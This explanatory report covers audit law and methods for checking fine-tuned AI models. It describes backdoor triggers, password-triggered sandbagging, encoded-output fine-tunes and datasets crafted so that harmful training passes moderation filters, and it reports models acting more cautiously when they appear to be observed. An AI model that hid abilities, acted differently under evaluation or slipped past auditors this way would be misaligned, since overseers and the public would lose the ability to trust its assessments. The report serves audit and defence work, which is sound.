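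Legislators weakened one of AB 1405's independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are participating in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterwards may hesitate to insist on seeing material the company doesn't want to show.

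### The federal bill

Three Republicans and three Democrats are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on 23 July 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that several AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to the same class of models as the Illinois law, but it defines large companies mainly by their AI spending. A large frontier developer would have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. This could include a well-funded start-up with too little revenue to need an auditor in Illinois. Fine-tuning and modification count towards the spending, but a company must first be a frontier developer,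 a term the bill defines in much the same ambiguous way as the Illinois law.

Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor would get timely access to the "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information that the audit reasonably requires. An auditor who wants to test a modified model or question the engineers who fine-tuned it would have a stronger case under this wording than under the Illinois law, which refers only to materials.

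Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer could impose only security measures narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access.

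The licence would give verifiers a further reason to insist on access rather than settle for a slide presentation about a risky fine-tune. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer had failed to carry out.

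The bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are adding a feature, releasing weights and enabling a new fine-tuning capability. A company that opens a fine-tuning service would therefore have to publish a new transparency report before any customer had modified anything, which makes sense because fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards. But a change to the weights alone fits the definition poorly. A developer that retrained its chatbot and offered it through the same website could argue that the deployment had not changed. The Commerce Department official in charge would have 180 days after enactment to set more precise criteria.

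The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing their own obligations on frontier developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that the bill would displace these laws even though its own provisions might not survive review, and criticizes its lack of whistleblower protections. That omission matters for audits of modified models because an employee may be the only person who can tell an auditor that a fine-tune is missing from the records.

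### Europe's "appropriate" access

The EU's Code of Practice applies to fewer companies but is more specific about what evaluators need. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models. They can skip this if they can't find a suitable evaluator, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A company might use the second exception for a fine-tune it considers harmless, although an outside test could be the best way to check.

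The Code calls for evaluators to receive access and information appropriate to the risk and the type of test. This can include a version of the model with few safeguards, so evaluators can see what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

Companies and evaluators have reasons to disagree about how much access is appropriate. Wider access takes up a company's staff time and increases the risk that somebody steals the weights. An evaluator with narrow access can report finding nothing wrong, but can't tell how reliable that finding is. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels to make choices about access more explicit. But if a provider can place a fine-tune at the lowest level by calling it a minor update, the evaluator will learn little about what the update did.

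Voluntary standards can reach smaller companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published auditing guidelines in June 2026 that cover providers of fine-tuned models. The support firm's customers could use their contracts to require an audit under these guidelines, whatever the size of the model.

### AI Assurance Levels

None of these laws specifies how confident an auditor has to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tie an audit's conclusion to its length and the auditor's access. Each level includes the access granted at lower levels.

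| Level | Length | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of the model, with output probabilities and the option to switch off safety filters; limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated testing; undisclosed training; intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
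| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; subsets of training data; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
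| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 feasible immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with substantial investment.

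Auditors first see training data at AAL-2, and then only part of it. An auditor who sees a subset of the support firm's 10,000 conversations could easily miss a backdoor planted in 100 of them. If the firm picked the subset, it could leave out all 100. At AAL-3, auditors get the full training data and white-box access to the weights, and they carry out comprehensive interpretability research for the first time. One feature of AAL-1 suits modified models. It gives auditors API access to several versions, so they can give the original and modified models the same prompts.

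The levels are a poor guide to finding hidden fine-tunes. Auditors at AAL-2 can't detect undisclosed training runs, and the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-3 rules out only runs above an agreed size. A harmful fine-tune can be far smaller than any threshold meant to catch major training runs. If a company trained a frontier model openly and then added a backdoor in an afternoon, auditors below AAL-4 might not catch it with confidence. This difficulty applies to searching a whole company for secret training, and the task is narrower when an auditor already has the modified model and a trusted copy of the original.

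The order of the levels also reflects the priorities of companies that keep their weights secret. White-box access is among the most sensitive things they can grant, so it makes sense to reserve it for expensive, multiyear audits. The support firm, by contrast, could give an auditor the weights on the first day, because anyone can download its original model and its adapter holds only about 40 million numbers. Its training data also fits in a small file, although its customers' conversations would need protection. But even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost far more than a fine-tune that takes one chip less than an hour. For a small modifier, a short audit with white-box access would probably provide more information for the money than several weeks of API testing.

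### What each regime offers

The table compares what an outside auditor or evaluator could obtain under each regime.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Training data | Weights | Evaluation results | Interpretability artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | If reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary | Unredacted published summaries; more if reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary |
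| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Broadly the same developers | No right | No right | Published summaries | No right |
| California SB 813 | Anyone who chooses to hire a verifier | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with large AI budgets | If reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary | Unredacted published reports; more if reasonably necessary | If reasonably necessary |
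| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Model providers, including modifiers above the one-third threshold | Public summary only | No right | No right; the AI Office can request them | No right |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | If appropriate | If appropriate | If appropriate | If appropriate |
| AAL-1 | Frontier companies that agree to an audit | No | No, API only | Limited information | No |
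| AAL-2 | Same | Subsets | Grey-box access | Samples of test logs | None specified |
| AAL-3 | Same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Auditors produce their own |

None of these regimes expressly requires a company to supply the original weights alongside the modified ones, so an auditor who wants to compute the difference between them has to negotiate for both. The laws and the assurance levels also don't list existing interpretability work, such as a modifier's own probes, among the materials to hand over.

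Most modifiers don't face mandatory audits. The support firm doesn't, because its model is small and its use isn't high-risk in the EU. A hobbyist who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and publishes the result is also exempt, as is a chain of companies that each make a small change. If the narrow reading of the Illinois law is correct, the bank that fine-tunes a frontier open-weight model is exempt too, although a bank could do much more damage with a bad fine-tune than the support firm could.

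Customers of a fine-tuning API are in a similar position. If the host is a large frontier developer, its auditor under the Illinois law could ask how the host screens customers' training data for catastrophic risks. But the audit covers the host's compliance, and the law doesn't require the auditor to examine any particular customer's model.

According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law classifies systems by risk and requires high-risk ones to undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. Such a rule could apply to a small company with a small model if the use is high-risk.

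## What can evaluation results show about a modified model?

Under these regimes, auditors are most likely to receive evaluation results, if only as a published summary. These results are most useful when someone has run the same tests on the original and the modified model. Comparing them often reveals safeguards that ordinary fine-tuning has accidentally weakened, but it often misses behaviour that only particular prompts trigger, which gives modifiers an obvious way to hide something.

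### A refusal rate before and after

Suppose an auditor sends the same 500 harmful requests to the support firm's original model and its fine-tuned model. The original refuses 460 (92%) and the fine-tuned model refuses 410 (82%), a drop of 10 percentage points.

The 500 requests are only a sample of what people might ask, so the result has a margin of error. If the auditor had used a different 500 requests for each model, the standard formula would be:

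margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n is the number of requests per model, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The margin is 4.1 points. Because both models received the same requests, the auditor can get a smaller margin by counting only the requests on which they differed. If the fine-tuned model answered 60 requests that the original had refused, and refused 10 that the original had answered, the margin shrinks to 3.2 points, so the true fall is probably between 7 and 13 points. With 50 requests and the same proportions, the margin would be as large as the fall.

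This margin doesn't cover differences between one training run and the next. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up caused surprisingly large differences in safety results. If the support firm repeats its fine-tune on the same conversations, the auditor should test the new weights too.

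A refusal rate can improve for bad reasons, since a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The auditor should therefore also test the model on harmless requests that sound alarming and on some tasks that measure general ability.

### How much ordinary fine-tuning weakens safeguards

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early evidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on popular datasets, with no harmful intent, and gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness score rose in every case.

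Fine-tuning can also weaken safety in newer models. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data from up to five subjects, using LoRA and a single pass through the data. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, the fine-tuned model refused fewer harmful requests than the original. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, two medical fine-tunes scored lower than the Qwen3 models they came from.

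| Model | Fine-tuned on | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General instructions (Alpaca) | Most harmful answers | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | General instructions (Alpaca) | Most harmful answers | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Code | Refusals, mean of seven tests | 78.1% | 13.6% | Seth and colleagues |
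| Qwen3-4B | Code | Refusals, mean of seven tests | 65.5% | 65.2% | Seth and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,000 patient–doctor consultations | Refusals, one test | 87.0% | 57.5% | Seth and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Medical material | Safety score (higher is safer) | 6.40 | 4.85 | *JMedEthicBench* |

An auditor can't use the subject of the training data to predict how much damage fine-tuning will do. Of two models fine-tuned on code, one lost most of its refusals and the other lost almost none. Training on mathematics did little harm to any of the four models, but training on a set of general instructions lowered each one's score by 26 to 44 points.

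Some fine-tunes make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety fell in several medical fine-tunes but consistently improved in one, UltraMedical. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested models published by others. Of seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six scored lower on safety than the original and one scored 6 points higher. The average loss was 3.1 points. Han and Takahashi report 4.9 because they also count a version from before the original's instruction training. One of the seven was called "Abliterated", the usual label for a model edited to remove its refusals, yet it lost only 1.9 points. Either the edit barely worked or averaging over five safety tests hid its effect.

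Conclusions about a modified model's safety can depend on the choice of test. A medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one of Seth and colleagues' tests and 22.1% in another, so a modifier who reported only the first result could make the model look fairly safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that conclusions also depend on the grader, which is usually another language model. Fine-tuned models sometimes answer harmful requests with incoherent text, which automated graders judge unreliably.

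General tests can miss harms specific to a model's task. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell by only 4 percentage points. On prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, however, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of responses that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could be chance, but the rise in biased reasoning is harder to attribute to chance. For the support firm, a comparable test would be to ask the model to reveal another customer's records.

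### Measuring emergent misalignment

Testing a modified model only on the subject of its fine-tuning is not enough either, because emergent misalignment appears outside that subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark for comparing models before and after modification. Its developers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model on up to 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They removed items on the subject of the fine-tuning, so a model trained on insecure code, for instance, wasn't scored on requests for malware.

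Twelve of the datasets also had a control model, trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls barely changed, so the misbehaviour probably came from the bad answers rather than from the prompts or fine-tuning itself.

EMERGE reports each change as a fraction of the room the original model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 60% of answers before fine-tuning and 80% after, the shift is 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, shifts ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tasks also fell by almost 7 points. A different fine-tuning method might affect Qwen3.8-27B more, because its architecture is unusual and LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.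 The researchers trained each combination only once.

Most earlier studies asked models eight general questions and reported a single rate of misaligned answers. That rate tracks the overall amount of change well, but it can miss a change in one behaviour. Averaged across the eight models, the insecure-code fine-tunes had a misaligned-answer rate of zero on the eight questions, while discrimination shifted by 0.18. Fine-tuning on a set of bad mathematics answers also gave a rate of zero, while deception shifted by 0.31. An auditor should therefore ask for results by behaviour as well as the average.

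Even a broad set of questions can miss misbehaviour if none resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user's message mentioned boredom on a fishing trip, instead of on a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

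They found the same pattern with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data and harmless chat the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the model was instructed to format its answer as a Python string. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples removed the misalignment on the standard questions but not on prompts with code-related cues. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, if the test prompts contained similar cues. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment from that dataset.

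These results matter for the support firm because real training sets mix good and bad examples. If a few hundred of its 10,000 conversations show an agent deceiving customers about refunds, standard questions might miss a problem that questions about refunds would expose. The auditor needs some knowledge of the training data to write such targeted questions.

### Backdoors

A deliberate trigger is harder to find than a topic, because the modifier can choose any string of text. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and 100 harmful requests that each ended in three invented words and were paired with compliant answers. On 330 test instructions without those words, 4.2% of the model's answers were rated most harmful, compared with 1.8% for the original model. That 2.4-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about 2.6 points by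 the formula above, so a careful auditor would have found no clear change. With the three words added, the rate was 63.3%.

Sending more requests wouldn't have helped much, because there would be a trillion possible combinations even if the words came from a list of just 10,000. A clean result in a paired test therefore provides evidence about the kinds of prompts tested, but very little about backdoors.

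### Models that underperform on purpose

A modified model can also deceive an auditor by sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. For example, a model capable of hacking might hide that ability so that it appears too weak to need strict safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well auditors could detect sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the auditing game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

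A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging. The red team had trained the two sandbagging models from Llama-3.3-70B to imitate a much smaller model unless the input contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises with tools, and its "password" was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The three benign models included one that overused double negatives and one that switched languages while reasoning. The red team added these habits to arouse suspicion.

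The blue team received the weights and test results of all five models, but no information about their training. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one model correctly. It suspected all three benign models and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. It now identified Cedar and cleared one benign model but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it judged two of the five models correctly.

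Most usefully, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Models trained to respond to a password may also be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being trained to. The results come from ten models across a trial and the final game, and from only one blue team, so they can't provide a reliable detection rate.

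An auditor of a modified model should do better than the blue team, which wasn't allowed to compare a model with its original. In that comparison, Cedar would have looked like a 70-billion-parameter model that had become as weak as one with 8 billion. The modifier could still plausibly blame clumsy fine-tuning, since the seven public fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested lost an average of 9 points on knowledge and reasoning. The auditor could test that explanation by fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers, because an ability that returns after one example was probably there all along. This test requires access to fine-tune the model. To catch a model like Oak, the auditor would also have to think of testing its ability to hack with tools.

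A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes tests by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, which found in August 2026 that frontier models answer more cautiously when the user appears to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an auditor of the support firm's model should still make some test prompts look like ordinary customer messages.

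### What should come with a modifier's own results?

A modifier that runs its own tests can choose which results to report. Suppose the support firm's model truly refuses 82% of harmful requests, and the firm tests it ten times with 50 new requests each time. By chance alone, the best of the ten runs will show a refusal rate of about 90%. The firm could report only that run without falsifying any data.

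McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting evaluations, with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological abilities but expect it to extend easily to other subjects. It covers public reports, so an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can reasonably ask for more. The table adapts the checklist to modified models. Its requests for all transcripts and all failed runs go beyond the STREAM items, which are an example question and answer and the number of runs.

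| What the modifier should supply | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of both models, with hashes | Whether the tests used the weights now in service |
| All prompts, including system prompts | Whether both models received the same questions |
| Settings, number of runs and margins of error | Whether the result is repeatable |
| Filters and other safeguards active during the test | Whether the model or a filter stopped the harmful answers |
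| The grader, its instructions and its agreement with humans | Whether the scores mean what the modifier claims |
| All raw transcripts | Whether incoherent answers counted as safe |
| Failed, abandoned and unreported runs | Whether the modifier picked the best result |
| Methods, time and computing power spent on drawing out dangerous behaviour | Whether a low score reflects weak ability or little effort |

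McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details, such as questions about making pathogens, are too dangerous to publish. They recommend showing these to an independent third party and including its statement in the report.

STREAM assesses how clearly a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is, so a complete report can still describe a bad test. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving outside evaluators control over sampling settings and stable access to the same model version, so that they can repeat the developer's tests. The documents may still need explaining. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that having a million documents gets an auditor no further than having none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

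### Worst-case tests

If an organization publishes the weights of its modified model, anyone can modify them again, so tests of the published version don't show how dangerous it could become. A developer can estimate this by modifying the model as an attacker would and testing the result, as OpenAI did before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's abilities. Then they trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on biology with expert data and a web browser, and on cybersecurity with 264 hacking exercises.

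On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A report that gave only the first score would have left readers thinking the model lacked the knowledge. The cybersecurity training barely helped, and no version of the model could break into a simulated network without hints.

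OpenAI compared the results with those of its o3 model, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous ability. The attack version of gpt-oss scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In external tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, it performed about as well as o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the attack versions did not reach the High threshold. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

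SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also gave feedback. Their involvement makes the results more credible, but it was not an audit, because OpenAI chose the attacks, carried out the training and published only an outline of the method. The researchers say a real attacker might achieve more for several reasons, including the small training sets and simple tools used in the test. They also tested a near-final version of the model, not the weights that OpenAI released. The test reflects the training methods of August 2025, but an attacker can apply better methods to the released weights for years.

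In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended worst-case testing to 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences against tampering. They attacked the models in several ways and found that safeguards did not persist in any of them. An auditor of an open-weight release can therefore assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and should ask what the model could do without them.

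Most modifiers couldn't afford a test on OpenAI's scale, and many don't need one. The support firm trained its model on conversations that contained nothing about pathogens or hacking, so a good worst-case test of the original model would probably still apply. A company that fine-tunes the same model on virology papers or software exploits may have added dangerous knowledge, so the auditor should ask for a new worst-case test even if the model still refuses every harmful request.

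## What does the training data reveal?

An auditor who has only the original and modified models must guess which prompts to try, and is unlikely to guess a backdoor trigger made of three invented words. With the training data, the auditor can read the trigger after finding the examples that contain it. In the most direct experiment on this question, an AI auditor that could only prompt the two models flagged almost none of the harmful fine-tunes. When it could also read the data and design tests around it, it flagged about half. An auditor who reads the data can still miss a harmful modification, because a modifier can do harm with examples that all look harmless.

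### An AI auditor and 13 fine-tunes

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a set of tools and asked it to investigate one fine-tune at a time. The model chose each step itself, then rated the fine-tune's risk from 0 to 10.

The researchers made 13 fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Eight were harmful:

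- Two complied with harmful requests when the user supplied a particular system prompt.
- Two had learned a code, so a user could send a harmful request and receive the answer in encoded form.
- One had learned to write insecure code from the dataset with which Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment.
- One had learned to write insecure code only after a trigger.
- One had trained on 1,000 examples, of which 10 were harmful.
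- One had trained on sequences of numbers generated by a misaligned model.

The five benign fine-tunes were trained on general instructions, examples of helpful answers, questions about proteins and disease, Kashmiri texts, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

The auditor could read training examples one at a time and send the same prompt to both models. It could also run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, either unchanged or tailored, for instance by adding a suspected trigger to each. A summary tool used a smaller model to read the entire dataset in batches of 100 examples and copy out anything suspicious. Finally, the auditor could write and run Python code, which was most useful for encoding and decoding messages.

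Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of every fine-tune with each combination of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes and 100 of benign ones per combination. They counted every score at or above a threshold as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful fine-tunes but also causes more false alarms, so the table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
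|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, queries and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Dataset, queries and summary tool | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, queries and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, queries, tailored benchmark and summary tool | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
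| All tools, including Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

### Why the data helps

The training data was most useful for deciding what to test. With the dataset, queries and the standard benchmark, the auditor had a detection rate of 35.6% at a 1% false positive rate. When it could tailor the benchmark to what it had read in the dataset, the detection rate rose to 47.7%. With no false positives allowed, tailoring the benchmark raised the detection rate from 1.9% to 45.3%.

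In one audit, the auditing model read three examples from an encoded dataset, worked out the code and sent both the original and fine-tuned models an encoded request for dangerous instructions. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled, while the fine-tuned model answered it in code. In another audit, the auditing model found a string of characters that recurred in the data and put it in front of harmful requests, which the fine-tuned model then stopped refusing. Without the data, the auditing model would have had no basis for either test. Most of the harmful fine-tunes looked fairly safe under ordinary prompts, which explains why audits that relied on queries alone detected so little.

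A human auditor could work the same way. Suppose 100 of the support firm's 10,000 conversations contain a certain order number, followed each time by a reply that reveals another customer's address. An auditor who finds one of these conversations can put the order number into 50 new messages and see how the model responds.

### Why more tools did not always help

With no false positives allowed, the auditor detected only 6.2% of harmful fine-tunes with the full set of tools, less than with the dataset alone. At a threshold of 9, it raised an alarm in 90 of 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes and in one of 100 audits of benign ones. Eliminating that single false alarm meant raising the threshold to 10, which only 10 audits of harmful fine-tunes reached. The "no false positives" column therefore depends heavily on chance and is a poor basis for choosing between tools.

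But extra tools also caused a problem by helping the auditor find faults in benign models. The Kashmiri fine-tune sometimes answered harmful requests, though not usefully. The auditor also gave the protein fine-tune high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information. Egler and colleagues accept that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a benign model. The auditor should therefore check whether the same prompt also works on the original model. If it does, fine-tuning isn't the cause.

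Some of the false alarms may also have been justified. The general instructions came from Alpaca, and training on Alpaca weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in Qi and colleagues' experiment. Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misbehaviour after training on insecure code requested for teaching. Egler and colleagues classed both datasets as benign because they wanted to identify malicious customers of a fine-tuning service. An auditor judging whether a modified model is safe would also want to know about accidental damage.

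### How much is an alarm worth?

Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful fine-tunes are rare. The share of alarms that are correct is:

correct share = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of fine-tunes that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Suppose a provider hosts 100,000 fine-tunes and one in 1,000 is harmful. With all its tools, the auditor would flag about 56 of the 100 harmful fine-tunes and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 5% of the flagged fine-tunes would be harmful. If one in 100 were harmful, it would flag 562 harmful and 990 harmless fine-tunes, and 36% of those flagged would be harmful.

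The true figures could be worse. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a false positive rate as high as about 5%. At that rate, only around 10% of alarms would be correct, even if one fine-tune in 100 were harmful. The 100 audits also covered only five benign fine-tunes, which can't represent everything businesses do with a model.

The AI auditor's low accuracy matters less to someone hired to examine a single model. The AI auditor has to justify its score with evidence, so a person can resend the same prompts and see whether the harmful answers recur. A clean result is harder to check. If one fine-tune in 100 is harmful, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is harmful from 1% to about 0.4%.

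Repeating the audit improved detection. In one variant, a lead auditor with access to only the dataset and queries received the conclusions of ten separate audits and then investigated further. It detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same access. A single audit cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tune cost $120, so ten audits and a lead auditor would still be cheap for the support firm.

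The choice of model also affected the results. With the dataset and queries, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B did worse because it often failed to bring out the harmful behaviour.

### Newer auditors

Models have improved greatly since Claude Sonnet 4, so repeating the experiment would probably produce higher detection rates. But a stronger model can't necessarily predict how training on a dataset will change a model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI forecasters to read a dataset and predict, before any training, whether it would make a given model more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other specific way. They then compared the predictions with what happened after fine-tuning.

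Each forecaster's score is how often it would rank a randomly chosen case with the problem above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The 17 frontier models tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. On a test set split evenly between the two outcomes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time.

A more structured method scored 0.80. An older model, GPT-5, searched the dataset and wrote a short report on any corrupting patterns and how common they were. A model then used the report to rate how consistently the data pushed towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often each problem had appeared in earlier fine-tunes and how often the original model already showed it. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the formula, the method scored 0.785 on the same inputs. Most of the improvement therefore came from reading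 the data systematically rather than from using a newer model.

Chen and colleagues also found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model or the type of misbehaviour, which is a strong reason to ask modifiers for their data. But the forecasts are too unreliable to replace tests of the finished model. The experiments covered only datasets of 1,000 examples and used multiple-choice questions to measure misbehaviour, and the answers may not predict how a model acts in conversation.

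In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) weakened the safeguards of several OpenAI models with training data that looks like a legitimate customer's attempt to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. They consider it almost impossible to infer harmful intent from such data, so an auditor still has to test the finished model.

### When every example looks harmless

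The most common way to screen training data is to run a filter over each example separately and reject the dataset if too many fail. This works if the harmful material is explicit, such as questions about weapons paired with full answers. If the examples are harmful only in combination, each one contains little that the filter can detect.

Egler and colleagues ran their eight harmful datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In the dataset with 10 harmful examples out of 1,000, it flagged some harmless examples, including a reflection on people's fear of death, but none of the harmful ones. A modifier could truthfully report that it had removed everything the tool flagged from this dataset, even though all 10 harmful examples remained.

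Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, showed that a better filter would not solve the problem. They built datasets from ordinary exchanges like those the original model might have produced. The harmful information lay in a pattern across the examples, so no single example contained evidence of it. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4o correctly answered 98% of a set of forbidden multiple-choice questions. Filters that examined one exchange at a time, including a stricter one the researchers built, rarely flagged its answers.

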